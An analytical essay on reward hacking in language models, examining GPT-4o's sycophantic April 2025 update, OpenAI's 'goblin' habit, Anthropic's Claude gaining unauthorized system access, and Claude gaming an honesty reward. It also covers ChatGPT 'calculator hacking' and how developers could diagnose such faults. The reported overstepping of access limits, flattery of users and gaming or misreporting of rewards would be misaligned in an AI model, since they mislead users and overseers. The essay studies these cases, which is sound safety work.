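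Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's preliminary explanation includes both recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and the test set-up. Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. US Representative Casar's office said in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions on several matters, including the task prompts and the models' reasoning. Those records could help show whether a model misread an instruction. Determining whether training missed a violation or penalized it too weakly would also require the scores from training.

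Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases in which Claude overstepped limits while pursuing a task, with minimal real-world impact. These cases are examples of behaviour under task pressure, but nobody has established a link to errors in a learned norm model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday,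 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29 and said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin" and compared OpenAI's longer account of May 2 to a good report on a service outage.

The second account describes the training. OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy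 in check". The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish how it weighted the signals or compare versions trained with and without the new one, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release:

- Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
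- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though sycophancy was not something they had been asked to check.

The company released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called the release the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because the two relied on much the same information. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings could be expected to do well on them.

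OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

### An exploited error or a badly weighted sum?

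OpenAI's statement about the main signal suggests a weighting problem. Suppose that signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while user ratings score them 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{candid} = 8 - 2w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 5 + 4w$$

The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.5. The main signal is correct for both answers, and the developer can fix the problem by lowering $w$.

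But the main signal could also have penalized flattery only slightly. If it scores the flattering answer 7.9, the candid answer still scores higher overall when $w$ is zero, so the signal is "holding sycophancy in check", but the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.03. Any useful weight on the ratings would then produce sycophancy, and the developer would have to correct the main signal. OpenAI's statement fits both versions.

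The ratings are a second possible source of error. Users had rated only responses they had seen, so a learned model presumably predicted ratings for new responses during training, although OpenAI does not say so. Such a model could have overrated flattery that real users would dislike, but this is less likely because users who tried the new version in the trial seemed to like it. More likely, the ratings measured the wrong thing. People can approve of an answer that is bad for them, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case similarly describes sycophancy as tailoring responses to exploit quirks in human evaluators.

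The published evidence therefore best fits a badly weighted sum of reward signals, in which a signal that rewarded approval had too much influence. Training arguably also exploited the gap between what users approve of and what is good for them. But the evidence does not show that a norm model wrongly accepted sycophantic answers. Withdrawing the update doesn't settle the question either, because it reversed all the changes at once.

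### Developers' reports with a stated cause

The clearest case of a developer tracing behaviour to a reward signal involves a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. When the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

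OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. If mentioning creatures made no difference to the score, the expected figure would be about half. The comparison does not show that the words themselves raised the score, since answers that mention these creatures may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing the word and scoring the answer again would separate the word's effect from that of the answer's general playfulness.

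The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own outputs became training examples, which reinforced the habit. It withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also had the habit. A norm model's mistake in one kind of task could spread in the same way, and checking only that kind of task would not reveal how far it had spread.

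Anthropic's case is closer to a norm. In February 2026, the company was training Claude Mythos Preview with several rewards, including one meant to encourage honesty. The model kept gaming that reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and continued from a version that had not learned these habits. Restarting from an earlier model was also the most reliable choice in the experiments on iterated RLHF.

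Extra caveats may or may not be dishonest. A true caveat can still mislead if it hedges a claim that the model has good reason to believe. In that case, the honesty reward gave a high score to a form of dishonesty, which is the same error a norm model makes when it misses a violation. If the caveats were merely useless, the case is more like the summaries that avoided factual errors by leaving out numbers. In both cases, adding caveats was an easy way for the model to raise its honesty score.

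Anthropic also reviewed its training environments, which combine a task with a way of scoring it. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during a pause of about a month that began in April 2026, for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

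To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, this model was willing to take harmful actions to succeed at its tasks. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several released models did. This is stronger evidence of cause than an incident report, because the researchers chose the flawed rewards themselves. Anthropic hypothesizes that similar flaws contributed to its summer incidents, but does not think that cheating in training was the only cause.

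The experiment does not isolate learned norm models, since an environment may be exploitable for many other reasons. Many of the examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, involve agents that cheat on automated tests of their work. A fixed test can have a loophole even if no learned judgement is wrong. These cases show that models find flaws in scoring that they can exploit, but they are weak evidence of how often learned norm models have such flaws.

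### Records that would identify the cause

Developers publish some measurements of behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to label misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. One category was "calculator hacking", in which the chatbot used its web browser to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched for something. The researchers call this a new form of reward hacking. The rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4, although they had forecast 1.7. The figures include no reward scores, so they can't show whether the training reward had come to favour this behaviour.

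The violations a developer finds also depend on how it searches. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT was at fault. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The judgements of more capable models matched human experts' labels more closely. But a search that starts from unhappy users would probably miss much sycophancy, because users tend to like flattery.

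To diagnose a case, a developer would need the norm model's scores and independent labels for the same outputs. At regular points in training, the developer could save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, along with each answer's task reward, norm score and penalty weight. People, or a model that had no part in the training, would then label the answers without seeing the scores. Lee and colleagues collected much of this for their experimental chatbots. The different causes should leave different traces:

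| Cause | Norm model's prediction for the violations | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too low | Likely violation | A larger λ makes them rarer |
| Missed violations that training exploits | Acceptable | Labelled violations increase while predicted ones stay level or fall |
| Training labels that reflect the wrong norm | Acceptable | The people who supplied those labels approve of the outputs |
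| Misread instruction | Either | Clearer wording makes them rarer |

If the scores from before training show that missed violations were already as common, the norm model is at fault, but the search for reward did not make them more common. With scores from enough points in training, the developer could also plot the kind of curve that researchers have plotted for overoptimization in controlled experiments.

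The goblin investigation came closest to this, with reward comparisons on the same task and a count of creature words over the course of training. It was easier than most cases because finding the word "goblin" requires only a text search, not judgment. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could still learn a good deal by using its original main reward signal to score the old and new versions' answers to the same prompts. A much lower score for the sycophantic answers would suggest that the problem was how the reward signals were weighted, while a nearly equal score would suggest that the main signal failed to detect sycophancy.

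Labelling is harder when violations are rare. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 answers would contain about one case of calculator hacking. A developer could label more of the answers that have a high task reward and a low predicted violation, since exploited errors should be concentrated there. The estimate of the overall rate would then need to be corrected for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still be random, because selecting answers by these scores may miss violations that earn an ordinary reward.
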